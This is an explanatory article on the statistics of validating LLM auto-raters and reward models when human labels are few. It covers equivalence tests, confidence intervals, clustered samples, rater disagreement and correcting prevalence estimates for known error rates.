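Suppose a developer fits a linear regression to 50 labels using 20 essay features that are unrelated to quality. On those 50 essays, the regression's scores will have a correlation of about 0.64 with the labels, because 20 adjustable weights can fit much of the random variation. On new essays, the correlation will be zero. The new scores will still have an average close to that of the labels and an SD about 85% as large, so their histogram will look reasonable. But their squared error will be about 75% higher than if the developer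 had given every essay the average label.

Something similar seems to have happened to a reward model for AI agents that use software tools. In *One Model to Critique Them All*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2025) first trained a model to predict a score between 0 and 1 for each response. They report that it learned to "mimic the score distribution in the training set" and did poorly on unfamiliar tasks, though they give no figures for this early experiment. The team was not short of labels, because a program produced the scores by comparing responses with reference answers. They then switched to asking the model which of two responses was better and swapped the order in a random half of the examples, so that a model that merely reproduced how often each answer occurs would be right only half the time.

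### Reward models trained on few labels

Research on training reward models with few labels mainly evaluates them by pairwise accuracy or by the results of using them. It seems rarely, if ever, to cite matching score distributions as evidence. One reason is that most of these models learn from pairs of responses, which are labeled with a preference but not with a score on a human scale.

*From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used the smallest training set, with 70 preference pairs. For each pair, a language model wrote criteria to explain the preference, checked whether they led a judge to the right choice, and revised them if not. The researchers then condensed the criteria into a rubric with five headings and tested it on four public benchmarks. With this rubric, the small model Qwen3-8B scored 80.9% on RewardBench 2, compared with 78.2% for a reward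 model of the same size from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) that was trained on 26 million pairs.

The rubric added only 6.5 points to Qwen3-8B's score, so the model was already right about 74% of the time before it used any of the 70 pairs. Most of its ability to judge responses came from its earlier training. Xie and colleagues conclude that preferences are "highly compressible", and the result is encouraging for anyone with few labels. But it shows only that 70 pairs can improve a model that is already a capable judge, and doesn't show that they are enough to train one from scratch.

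An ordinary reward model trained on a small set of pairs can be less accurate than the language model it was built from. In *GFRIEND*, Zhao, Bai and Zhao (2025) trained several kinds of reward model on 3,000 pairs, after removing prompts that also appeared in the test data. A standard Bradley-Terry reward model chose the preferred response in 46.7% of pairs on one public test set and 44.2% on another, slightly worse than guessing. The original language model scored 62.9% and 66.4% when simply asked which response was better.

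On medical questions, where the training and test pairs came from the same source, the Bradley-Terry model scored 68% and the untrained model scored 51%. The method Zhao and colleagues propose, which trains a model on many written judgments of each pair, scored 83%, and GPT-4o scored 81%. The test used 500 held-out medical pairs, so each figure is uncertain by a little over three points, and the order of the top two could be due to chance.

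*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) used ratings of single items. Eight people rated 100 short stretches of a simulated robot's movement for one or both of two tasks. The researchers trained five reward models on each person's ratings and used each model to train a robot controller. They judged the reward models by how well the controllers did the task, not by whether the models' scores had the same distribution as the ratings.

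Their training method also ignores how often each rating occurs. At every step it takes one example from each rating level and compares the order of the predicted rewards with the order of the ratings. Participants used four to 12 levels, and some gave a level to only one example, so a method that depended on the shape of the distribution would have had little data to estimate it from. Controllers trained this way learned faster and finished with better performance than those trained with an older method, which pushes the predictions for each level towards the middle of a preset range.

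Another way to use fewer human labels is to choose which pairs people label. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) does this and evaluates the resulting reward models by accuracy and best-of-n sampling. Pairs chosen for their value in training are not a random sample, so a developer needs a separate set for validation. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise recommends judging reward models by accuracy on held-out pairs, calibration and the behaviour of the trained model.

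Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, describes current validation of auto-raters as ad hoc, typically limited to reporting agreement between human and machine, with very little guidance on how many human ratings to collect.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean equal

*Performance of ChatGPT on optometry and vision science exam questions* based its finding of "non-significant discrepancies" on eight answers. GPT-3.5 wrote all eight in response to one question about prescribing spectacles, and one of the researchers marked them. The researcher's median mark was 62.5, compared with 70 for GPT-4 (p = .36), 75 for o1, a later OpenAI model (p = .10), and 77.5 for GPT-3.5 (p = .04). Only GPT-3.5's median differed significantly from the researcher's.

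A test on eight answers can detect only a very large gap. If the differences between o1's marks and the human marks had a standard deviation of 12 points, the average gap would have to exceed ten points to be significant in a paired t-test. The study's plots show that the machines' marks were fairly close to the human marks on the better answers and higher on the weaker ones. The paper mentions the higher marks and advises caution, but its summary lists the lack of a significant difference as a sign of ChatGPT's potential as a grader.

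A grader that ranks items badly can also pass a paired t-test more easily, as in the earlier example with 100 essays. When a grader's scores have the same SD as the labels, σ, the standard error of the average difference over n items is σ√(2(1 − r)/n), which grows as the correlation r between scores and labels falls.

The table shows what this means for graders that score 50 items an average of 0.25 label SDs too high. A grader passes if the test finds no significant difference at the 5% level.

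| Correlation with labels | Standard error of the gap | Smallest significant gap | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 77% |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 59% |
| 0.7 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 39% |
| 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 3% |

All four graders are equally lenient, yet the useless one usually passes and the best one almost always fails. An independent-samples t-test treats all four like the useless one, so it would usually pass each of them.

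Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, measured how many essays it takes to detect a gap between average machine and human scores. They started with five essays and added five at a time until a 95% confidence interval for the gap excluded zero. The results below are for one model, Llama-3.1-70B, scoring three aspects of writing from 1 to 5. The correlations are approximate and follow from the reported gaps, SDs and quadratic weighted kappa (QWK).

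| Aspect | Average gap | Essays needed to detect it | QWK | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | −1.04 | 5 | .20 | .50 |
| Cohesion | −0.12 | 70 to 85 | .57 | .58 |
| Content | +0.02 | 340 in one set, not detected among 6,508 in another | .41 | .43 |

Someone comparing averages would reject the grammar scores after five essays but could accept the content scores after thousands. Yet the grammar scores, if anything, correlated better with the labels. Adding about one point to each grammar score would raise their QWK to roughly .49, above that of the content scores, whose errors can't be corrected by adding a constant. Kucia and colleagues sensibly recommend using a small labelled set to correct such offsets. Their sample sizes are probably too low, though, because checking after every five essays and stopping at the first significant result makes a false positive more likely.

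Someone who wants to show that two averages are practically equal can use an equivalence test:

1. Before looking at the scores, choose a margin, which is the largest gap that would not matter. The SMD limit used in educational testing, 0.15 label SDs, is one candidate.
2. Calculate the 90% confidence interval for the average difference between grader score and label.
3. Conclude that the averages are equivalent only if the whole interval lies within the margin on both sides of zero.

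The 90% interval corresponds to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against each end of the margin. With this procedure, a small sample makes it harder to declare equality. With 50 items and a correlation of zero, the interval extends 0.34 SDs either side of the observed gap, so the grader cannot pass even if the observed gap is zero. At a correlation of 0.9, the interval extends 0.11 SDs, and the grader passes if the observed gap is below about 0.04. If the true gap is zero, an 80% chance of passing requires about 760 items at a correlation of zero, 230 at 0.7 and 80 at 0.9.

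An equivalence test therefore favours the better grader when labels are scarce. It still compares only averages, so it can replace the t-test but not a measure of per-item agreement.

### How precisely small samples measure agreement

Measures of per-item agreement are also uncertain in small samples. The usual confidence interval for a correlation takes three steps:

1. Convert r to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), whose sampling error is close to a bell curve.
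2. Add and subtract 1.96/√(n − 3).
3. Convert both limits back to correlations.

The table gives 95% intervals for two correlations and for a pairwise accuracy of 70%. For pairwise accuracy, n is the number of independent pairs.

| n | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 | Pairwise accuracy of 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.07 to 0.77 | 0.37 to 0.87 | 48% to 85% |
| 50 | 0.26 to 0.68 | 0.52 to 0.82 | 56% to 81% |
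| 100 | 0.34 to 0.63 | 0.58 to 0.79 | 60% to 78% |
| 200 | 0.39 to 0.60 | 0.62 to 0.76 | 63% to 76% |

When a grader's score distribution matches that of the labels, a correlation of 0.7 on 50 items could come from a grader that barely beats constant scoring or from a very good one. If the observed correlation is 0.7, it takes about 40 items to show that the true correlation is above 0.5, and about 130 to show that it is above 0.6.

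The number of labels needed depends on the claim. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends at least 30 human labels per condition when a study uses an auto-rater to compare averages. It also suggests improving or abandoning the auto-rater if its squared correlation with the labels is below 0.2 (a correlation below about 0.45). With 30 labels, an observed correlation of 0.45 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.10 to 0.70, which gives little basis for deciding whether the true correlation is above or below 0.45.

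Samples of around 200 are more informative, but the estimates are still uncertain. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), a study of bias in chatbots, validated its auto-rater on 198 answers that each had three human ratings. The Spearman correlation was 0.557 for how technical an answer was (95% interval roughly 0.45 to 0.65) and 0.423 for how helpful it was (roughly 0.30 to 0.53). The intervals overlap, so the auto-rater may not be better at judging technicality than helpfulness.

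Even 200 human preference labels can be too few to fit a Bradley-Terry model. *DIAL* (2026), which presents a method for combining LLM judges with human preferences, repeatedly split its data and tried to fit this model to the human preferences alone. The best-fitting scores were finite in only 4% of splits with 100 labels and 38% with 200. A competitor that wins all its comparisons gets an infinite score, which happens easily when each competitor has only a few comparisons.

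*DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two reward models on pairs of responses for which people had voted for a winner. One was the public 8-billion-parameter model from *Skywork-Reward-V2*, and the other was an unreleased model from Arena, the company behind Chatbot Arena. The paper gives the accuracies, and the margins of error below are approximate 95% intervals calculated from the number of pairs.

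| Subject | Pairs | Public model | Arena's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 57.3% ± 6.9 | 73.9% ± 6.2 |
| Mathematics | 120 | 70.8% ± 8.1 | 87.5% ± 5.9 |
| Other expert questions | 200 | 65.5% ± 6.6 | 71.5% ± 6.3 |
| Everyday questions | 376 | 59.6% ± 5.0 | 74.2% ± 4.4 |

The paper calls Arena's model "substantially more human-aligned" in every domain. The evidence is strong in mathematics, where Arena's model was right on 20 more of the 120 pairs than the public one, a gap that would be significant however the two models' mistakes overlapped. On the other expert questions, it was right on 12 more of the 200 pairs. If the models' mistakes were unrelated, that gap could easily be due to chance (p of about .2). If Arena's model was right on every pair that the public one got right, the gap would be highly significant. Reporting how many pairs only one of the models got right would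 show whether the gap is significant.

The coding result also shows why a developer should collect labels for the task at hand. The public model did well on RewardBench 2, where guessing would score 25%, but on coding questions from real users it was only a little better than a coin flip.

### Reusing labels and sharing prompts

Developers often try many prompts for an auto-rater and keep the one that agrees best with the labels. Suppose they test 20 prompts on the same 50 items, and all 20 have a true correlation of 0.5 with the labels. If the sampling errors were independent, the best prompt would have an observed correlation of about 0.68. With 200 items, it would be about 0.59. Real prompts share the same items and usually the same language model, so their errors are related and the inflation is smaller, but the best prompt's observed correlation still overstates its true correlation.

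Some apparent improvements come from the language model's randomness. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026), a study of medical questions about images, varied the wording of an auto-rater's rubric and compared its verdicts on 200 answers with a person's. Changing the wording altered no more verdicts than rerunning the original rubric, so a developer who picked the rubric that best matched the person would mainly have been picking by chance.

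*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* advises tuning a judge on data that does not overlap with the labelled study data, and checking any improved judge on another held-out set. Holding labels back is harder when there are few of them. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) treats the design of a judge panel as a problem of allocating limited labels, since each added judge may bring information but also uses up labels for fitting and validation. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found that the main failure in combining noisy judges was miscalibrated raw scores, which is a reason to use some of the labels for a simple calibration with few parameters.

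Responses to the same prompt also provide less information than as many unrelated ones. If a grader misunderstands a question, it will probably misjudge several of the answers. When items come in groups of m and their errors have a correlation of c within each group, the variance of their average is 1 + (m − 1)c times as large as for independent items. Four responses to each of 100 prompts make 600 pairs within prompts. If the correctness of two pairs from one prompt has a correlation of 0.3, the variance is 1 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.5 times as large, so the 600 pairs provide only as much information as 240 independent pairs. The margin of error on a pairwise accuracy of 70% is then 5.8 points instead of 3.7.

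In *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions*, Takami, Tateisi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mark answers that 11 language models gave to open questions from Japan's national school assessment. Across the models, the correlation between accuracy as marked by GPT-4o and accuracy as marked by people was .90 in science, .60 in mathematics and about zero in Japanese.

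There were only ten open questions in science, ten in mathematics and four in Japanese. Even if the questions were a perfect sample, the interval for the mathematics correlation would run from 0 to .88 because there were only 11 models. Takami and colleagues suggest the small number of questions as one reason for the result in Japanese and advise caution in using the auto-rater for that subject. Adding language models would increase the number of answers but would not make up for having only four questions.

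A cluster bootstrap accounts for this grouping by drawing whole prompts at random with replacement, keeping all the responses to each one, and recalculating the measure. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Li and colleagues' *DualEval* resamples questions in this way to check how stable its ranking of language models is, but it gives no intervals for the accuracy of the reward models.

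### A validation design for 200 labels

Suppose a company wants an auto-rater to score its chatbot's answers from 1 to 5 and can afford 200 labels.

1. The company writes down what the scores are for, which measure matters most and what result would be good enough. For reporting the quality of single answers, this might be a correlation whose 95% interval lies wholly above 0.5 and a clearly lower squared error than simpler graders.
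2. It draws 200 answers to different prompts from the ones the auto-rater will actually have to score. If the auto-rater will instead choose among answers to the same prompt, the company draws four answers to each of 50 prompts.
3. It sets aside 140 answers for the final test and uses the other 60 for choosing a prompt and adjusting the scale. Any answers that share a prompt stay in the same group.
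4. People label the answers without seeing the auto-rater's scores, as the annotator did in *Adapt or Calibrate?*. The company stores each label next to the auto-rater's score for the same answer.
5. It fixes the prompt and the scale adjustment, then runs the auto-rater once on the 140 test answers.

A random sample may contain very few bad answers if most of the chatbot's answers are good. The company can instead sample evenly across the auto-rater's scores, but this raises the correlation between those scores and the human labels. If the correlation is 0.5 across all answers, it will be about 0.65 in a sample whose auto-rater scores have 1.5 times the SD, although the auto-rater's errors are no smaller. Weighting the answers corrects this. If answers that the auto-rater scores at 1 make up 5% of all answers but 20% of the sample, each should get a weight of 5/20, or one quarter. Weighting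 usually widens the confidence intervals.

The company then compares the auto-rater with three simple graders on the same 140 answers. One is the auto-rater with its scores shuffled among the answers. The constant grader gives every answer the average label from the 60 tuning answers. The length-only grader predicts the label from an answer's word count, using a line fitted to those 60 answers.

Length alone can be a strong predictor of human scores. In one of the essay collections that Kucia and colleagues used, word count had a correlation of .71 with human scores, which would meet the usual .70 threshold in educational testing. After rescaling to the human mean and SD, word counts would have a QWK of about .71, compared with .60 for the best language model in the study. In the other two collections, the correlation was only .37 and .18, so the company has to measure the word-count baseline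 on its own answers.

Here is an invented example of the results for a random sample whose labels have an SD of 1. For the shuffled scores, the ranges cover 95% of shuffles.

| Grader | SMD | Correlation (95% interval) | MSE (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-rater | 0.05 | 0.70 (0.60 to 0.78) | 0.60 (0.46 to 0.74) |
| Auto-rater, shuffled | 0.05 | 0 (−0.17 to 0.17) | 2.0 (1.7 to 2.3) |
| Length only | 0.06 | 0.45 (0.31 to 0.57) | 0.80 (0.61 to 0.99) |
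| Constant | 0.08 | Undefined | 1.0 (0.77 to 1.23) |

All four graders meet the SMD limit of 0.15. The auto-rater meets the company's target for the correlation and clearly ranks answers better than their length does. Its advantage in squared error is less certain because the two MSE intervals overlap. Those intervals don't account for both graders having scored the same answers, so the company should bootstrap the difference between the two errors directly. The 90% interval for the auto-rater's average gap runs from −0.06 to 0.16, so even 140 labels are not quite enough to show that its average is within 0.15 of the human average.

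A validation report should include these intervals, the means and SDs, and the full table of scores against labels. It should also state how many prompts the company tried and how it selected the answers. If the auto-rater misses the target, the company can study the 140 test answers to find out why and revise the prompt. Those answers then become tuning data, so the company needs a new set of labeled answers to test the revised auto-rater.

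## Human raters who disagree with each other

Measuring per-item agreement requires a label for every item, but on some questions people disagree about what the label should be. Two sensible readers can differ over whether a comment is toxic or a summary is readable without either making a mistake. This disagreement is probably the best argument for comparing distributions, because on such questions a grader may need to reproduce the spread of human opinion.

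### The case for reproducing the spread

The argument has six steps and a conclusion:

1. On some questions, careful raters give different answers for good reasons, such as reading the question differently.
2. Where they do, no single score is right.
3. Measures of per-item agreement compare the grader with a single label.
4. These measures therefore count some defensible scores as errors.
5. What people do provide is a distribution of ratings, so developers should judge a grader by whether it reproduces that distribution.
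6. A grader whose histogram matches the human histogram reproduces it.
7. Matching histograms are therefore good evidence for a grader after all.

The first five steps are mostly right. Step 6 is false because it changes what "distribution" means, from the ratings that different people give one item in step 5 to the pooled distribution of everyone's ratings of all the items.

Suppose a large group of people say whether each of four comments is toxic, and two graders estimate the share who will say yes.

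| Comment | People who say "toxic" | Coin-flip grader | Reversed grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| B | 70% | 50% | 30% |
| C | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| D | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| All four | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Both graders match the pooled distribution exactly but get every comment wrong. The coin-flip grader predicts an even split on comment A, although nine in ten people agree about it. The reversed grader predicts the right amount of disagreement for every comment but assigns the majority to the wrong label.

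A grader that estimated every comment's distribution correctly would also match the pooled distribution, which is the average of the four. But the pooled distribution doesn't show how much raters disagree about each comment. If every rater called two of the comments toxic and no rater called the other two toxic, the pooled share would still be 50%.

### Training and scoring on each item's distribution

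Developers can score a grader on each item's distribution directly. A common measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ p · ln(p/q)

Here p is the share of people who give a rating, q is the grader's probability for it, and the sum covers all possible ratings of one item. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. It averages 0.23 over the four comments for the coin-flip grader and 1.05 for the reversed one.

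Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, trained language models to lower this divergence. They compared the model's probability for each rating with the ratings people had given the same item, and added a smaller reward for favouring the most common rating. Because a few raters give only a rough estimate of the spread of opinion, they trained against the distribution that the model matched worst among those within a small distance of the observed one.

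The table compares this method with ordinary training on the most common human rating, using Qwen2.5-7B. Accuracy is how often the model's most probable rating matched the most common human rating.

| Dataset | KL, ordinary training | KL, distribution training | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 0.72 | 0.31 | 92.6% | 93.0% |
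| MNLI (the same task) | 0.74 | 0.23 | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| SummEval (quality of summaries) | 0.74 | 0.52 | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| MT-Bench (which chatbot answer is better?) | 0.83 | 0.68 | 63.0% | 63.6% |

On the first two datasets, the divergence fell by more than half while accuracy hardly changed. So the objection is right that agreement with a majority label can miss a real difference between graders. Before any training, Qwen2.5 had an accuracy of 83.1% on SNLI but a divergence of 2.08. A grader that always gave each of the three answers a probability of one third would have a divergence of only about 0.85, assuming natural logarithms. The untrained model often picked the right answer but gave far too little probability to the others that people might choose.

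Data for this kind of scoring is scarce because, as Chen and colleagues point out, most datasets have one rating per item. Even five ratings per item can fail to reveal disagreement. If 70% of people would call a comment toxic, five randomly chosen raters will all agree about 17% of the time.

One rating per item is still enough to compare two graders. For each item, the developer takes −ln of the probability that the grader gave to the rating the person chose, then averages these values. On average, the result equals the KL divergence plus a term that is the same for every grader because it depends only on how much people disagree. For the four comments, it would be about 0.47 for a perfect grader, 0.69 for the coin-flip grader and 1.52 for the reversed one. The developer could see which grader is better, but not how far the better one is from perfect.

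For datasets with few raters, *Beyond Correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a compromise that groups items by their median or most common human rating, then compares the human and machine distributions within each group. This is stricter than comparing pooled distributions, and it would catch the reversed grader. But shuffling the machine's scores among the items in a group would leave the result unchanged. Elangovan and colleagues acknowledge that the measure can miss an item that every person rates 1 and the machine rates 4, and also recommend reporting agreement on items the human raters agree on.

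### When one rater sees several right answers

A single rater can also consider more than one rating correct. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this "rating indeterminacy" in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. Most rating tasks make the rater choose one anyway, which loses information.

In an example based on their illustration, 20% of raters think only "toxic" is a reasonable answer, 50% think only "not toxic" is, and 30% would accept either. If the raters who would accept either split evenly, 35% of all raters choose "toxic". If they all choose "not toxic", the figure is 20%, and if they all choose "toxic", it is 50%. An auto-rater could have the same 20/50/30 split as people and still differ from them by 30 percentage points in how often it chooses "toxic", if it always chose one label when either was acceptable and people always chose the other.

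Combining the ratings into a majority label loses still more information. With an even split, the label is "not toxic", although half the raters would accept "toxic". A website would need to know about that split if it wanted to remove any comment that half its raters could reasonably call toxic.

Guerdan and colleagues therefore recommend asking raters to mark every answer they consider reasonable. For each item, they compare the share of people who accept each answer with the share of the auto-rater's responses that accept it, then average the squared differences. They tested this on 11 rating tasks with eight commercial language models, asking each model ten times per item in both formats.

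The models broke ties differently. On one task, raters judged whether a summary was fluent. When a model chose the negative answer, the estimated probability that it would also have accepted the positive one ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 across models.

These differences changed which auto-rater looked best. On a toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first of eight models by agreement with people's forced choices, and Mistral Small ranked seventh. When Guerdan and colleagues scored the models against all the answers people would accept, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude's decisions about which comments to filter were 30% less consistent with people's. On the fluency task, choosing an auto-rater by one forced-choice measure added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries.

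However, nobody had asked the human raters which answers they would accept, so Guerdan and colleagues simulated this by assuming different tie-breaking habits, within the range they had estimated for the models. The reversal on toxicity therefore shows that forced choice could lead a developer to choose a poor auto-rater, but not how often this happens.

The remedies take fairly little work. A developer can add a "maybe" option and tell raters when to use it. If forced-choice ratings already exist, the developer can collect both kinds of rating for a subset of items. In the simulations, 100 such items were enough to choose a grader almost as well as with complete information. All of these comparisons still pair the grader's answer with people's answers to the same item.

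### Agreement by level of consensus

An overall agreement figure mixes items on which people agree with items on which they don't. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) separates these two groups in three software-engineering datasets. The largest has 1,163 summaries of code, each rated by three people. For each group, the paper compares the auto-rater with the median human rating, and each human rater with the median of the others. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

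The table shows GPT-4-turbo's results for how adequately a summary describes code written in the language Python.

| Human ratings | Summaries | GPT-4-turbo | Held-out person |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three the same | 183 | .68 | 1.00 |
| Two the same | 318 | .61 | .62 |
| All different | 68 | .41 | −.02 |
| All summaries | 569 | .63 | .75 |

GPT-4-turbo did worse than a person overall, but seems to do far better on the summaries that human raters disagreed about most. A developer might conclude that the model grades correctly where people are confused.

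He and colleagues checked this by putting a person in GPT-4-turbo's place. They held out one of the three raters, selected the summaries on which the other two disagreed, and scored the held-out person against those two. The person scored .39 above the human baseline, while GPT-4-turbo scored .30 above it on the same summaries. For Java code, the leads were .48 for the person and .26 for GPT-4-turbo.

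The apparent advantage comes from how the researchers select the items. If they pick a summary because two people rated it 2 and 4, those two must disagree about it. A third rating, which had no part in the selection, can easily fall between the two. Elangovan and colleagues found that when enough of the items are contested, even random ratings can seem to agree with people better than people agree with each other.

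Selecting items on which raters agree also inflates the human score, which is 1.00 by definition when the raters are unanimous. He and colleagues corrected for this on a dataset of commit messages, short notes describing code changes. They used five of the six raters to group the messages by level of agreement, then scored the sixth. On the messages with the most agreement, human agreement fell to .93 for how well a message described what had changed and .76 for how well it explained why. GPT-4 was still significantly worse than people on both.

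Comparing a grader with a median but people with each other can also favor the grader. The median of six ratings is steadier than any one of them, so it is easier to agree with. For the "why" rating on contested messages, GPT-4's agreement with the median was .63, while people's agreement with each other was .40. A held-out person's agreement with the median of the other five was .57, and GPT-4's lead over that was not significant.

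Newer models did not consistently do better. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored between .52 and .68 for adequacy on summaries that all three people had rated the same, where human disagreement can't explain the errors.

He and colleagues also propose a single score that gives more weight to items on which people agree. A score of 1 means that the auto-rater is as close to individual human ratings as people are to each other. A grader that draws its ratings at random from the pooled human distribution has an expected score of 0, so a grader can match that distribution perfectly and still score 0. GPT-4-turbo scored .66 for the adequacy of Python summaries. For the conciseness of Java summaries, the three newer models scored between −.32 and −.42, which means that random draws from the pooled distribution would have been closer to people's ratings than the models were.

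### Testing a grader against a held-out person

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* turns the comparison with a held-out person into a pass-or-fail procedure:

1. Hold out one human rater. On each item, compare that person's rating and the auto-rater's with the ratings of the remaining people.
2. Count the share of items on which the auto-rater is at least as close to the others as the held-out person is, and the share on which the person is at least as close as the auto-rater.
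3. Test whether the auto-rater's share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance for the cost of human work. The suggested allowance is 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.2 for experts.
4. Repeat this for every rater and correct for the number of tests. The auto-rater passes if it wins against at least half of them.

The procedure needs at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 items. It adjusts for how hard the task is. When people sorted pairs of associated words into 16 types of relationship, two raters agreed only 33% of the time. GPT-4o matched the majority answer on 38% of the pairs and passed. Two raters agreed 86% of the time on the sentiment of restaurant reviews, and a small Mistral model failed despite matching the majority on 78%.

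However, passing this test does not show that an auto-rater reproduces the range of human opinion. The paper proves that the ideal auto-rater for the test gives every item its majority rating or, on a numerical scale, its mean rating. Mean ratings vary less than individual ones, so where people disagree, the ideal auto-rater's ratings would not match the histogram of individual ratings.

The original test works badly when each person rates only a few items. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by repeatedly drawing three human ratings per item, replacing one with the auto-rater's and recalculating Krippendorff's alpha. The auto-rater passes if disagreement rises by significantly less than 10%. With one standard way of prompting, language models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. In 49 of those 71, agreement rose. This suits users who want the consensus,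 but not those who want to preserve differences of opinion, so the paper also offers them a version that fails an auto-rater for raising agreement too much as well.

They also show that a model can pass the test and still agree poorly with a particular group of raters. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when the researchers drew ratings from all raters. When they repeated the test within each of 13 demographic groups, only Gemma-3-12B passed in every group. The other three failed among Latinx raters.

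### How far disagreement lowers the ceiling

Disagreement among raters limits how well any grader can agree with them. The figures below show how often different graders would match a randomly chosen person's answer on the four comments.

| Grader | Agreement with a random person | Share called toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives the majority answer | 80% | 50% |
| Another random person | 70% | 50% |
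| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% |
| Answers at random with the reversed probabilities | 30% | 50% |

The best possible agreement is 80%, so a developer who demanded 90% would reject every grader. But agreement still separates good graders from bad ones, whereas the share of comments called toxic is the same for all four graders. A sensible developer would estimate the best possible agreement and judge each grader against it.

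On a numerical scale, the ceiling of √h on a grader's correlation with a single rater (h being the correlation between two raters) applies even when people differ for good reasons, because the average opinion about an item is still a definite quantity that a grader can predict. Averaging k raters per item raises the ceiling to the square root of

kh/(1 + (k − 1)h)

The code readability dataset from He and colleagues has nine raters, and the average agreement between two of them was only .18. If we treat that figure as a correlation, even a perfect predictor of average opinion could correlate only about .42 with one rater, but .81 with the average of all nine. When people disagree a lot, collecting more ratings per item makes per-item agreement much more informative.

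Matching the pooled distribution would be enough only if people's ratings had the same distribution for every item. Some datasets come close. Omar and colleagues used one in which people compared samples of computer-generated speech, and agreement between raters was .01. On that dataset, a grader that answered at random from the pooled distribution would do about as well as another person. But such ratings contain almost no information about which sample is better, and Omar and colleagues recommend collecting labels with an agreement of at least .2 before testing whether a model can replace the raters.

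## Estimating averages with an inaccurate grader

Sometimes a developer needs a grader only to estimate averages, such as a chatbot's mean score, the share of its answers that are harmful, or the average difference between two versions of it. Grading errors that cancel out don't affect these estimates. But whether errors cancel depends on the mix of answers, so an average that was right on the validation set can be badly wrong on new answers.

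### How a changing mix upsets the balance

Suppose a grader marks answers as good or bad, and correctly marks 70% of the good ones and 70% of the bad ones. If 50 of 100 answers are good, it marks 35 good answers and 15 bad ones as good. Its estimate that 50% are good is exactly right, although it misjudged 30 answers.

The developer then improves the chatbot until 80 of 100 answers are good. The grader now accepts 56 good answers and six bad ones, or 62% in total. It therefore shows an improvement of 12 points when the real improvement is 30.

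Let θ be the true share of good answers. The grader's sensitivity, q₁, is the share of good answers that it accepts, and its specificity, q₀, is the share of bad answers that it rejects. The share it reports is

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

When θ rises by one point, p rises by only q₁ + q₀ − 1 points, which is 0.4 in this example. Lee, Zeng and colleagues point out in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, a 2026 conference paper, that an imperfect judge's reported share is too high when few answers are good and too low when many are. The errors cancel at only one value of θ, which is 75% for a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity.

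| True share of good answers | Reported, 70% right on both kinds | Reported, 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity | Reported by coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 38% | 42% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| 75% | 60% | 75% | 50% |
| 80% | 62% | 78% | 50% |
| 95% | 68% | 87% | 50% |

Each of these graders would match the human average on some validation set, even the one that flips coins.

Machine-learning researchers call estimating class shares "quantification" and the uncorrected method "classify and count". This method is reliable when the new items have the same mix as the validation set, but then the human labels on the validation set already give an estimate of the average. A grader is useful for detecting how new items differ from the validation set, which it can do only if its scores are related to quality.

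Calibrating the grader on the validation set does not solve the problem. When half the answers are good, 70% of those the grader accepts and 30% of those it rejects are good, so scores of 0.7 and 0.3 are calibrated. On the improved chatbot's answers, these scores average 0.55, which is further from the true 80% than the raw acceptance rate of 62%.

Numerical scores understate changes in a similar way. If a grader matches the labels' mean and SD, its average score rises by about r points for each one-point increase in the label, where r is its correlation with the labels. Such a grader with a correlation of 0.7 would therefore show a one-point improvement as about 0.7 points, provided it scores answers of a given quality the same way before and after the improvement.

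The distortion is worst for rare events. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's answers are harmful, and a grader flags 90% of the harmful answers and 5% of the harmless ones. The grader then flags 5.9% of all answers, and about 85% of those flags are false alarms. If the developer halves the true rate to 0.5%, the flagged share falls only to 5.4%.

### Correcting for known error rates

If the developer knows the grader's sensitivity and specificity, solving the formula for θ recovers the true share:

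θ = (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1)

For the improved chatbot, this gives (0.62 + 0.70 − 1)/(0.70 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.80. The epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this estimator in 1978 to work out how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

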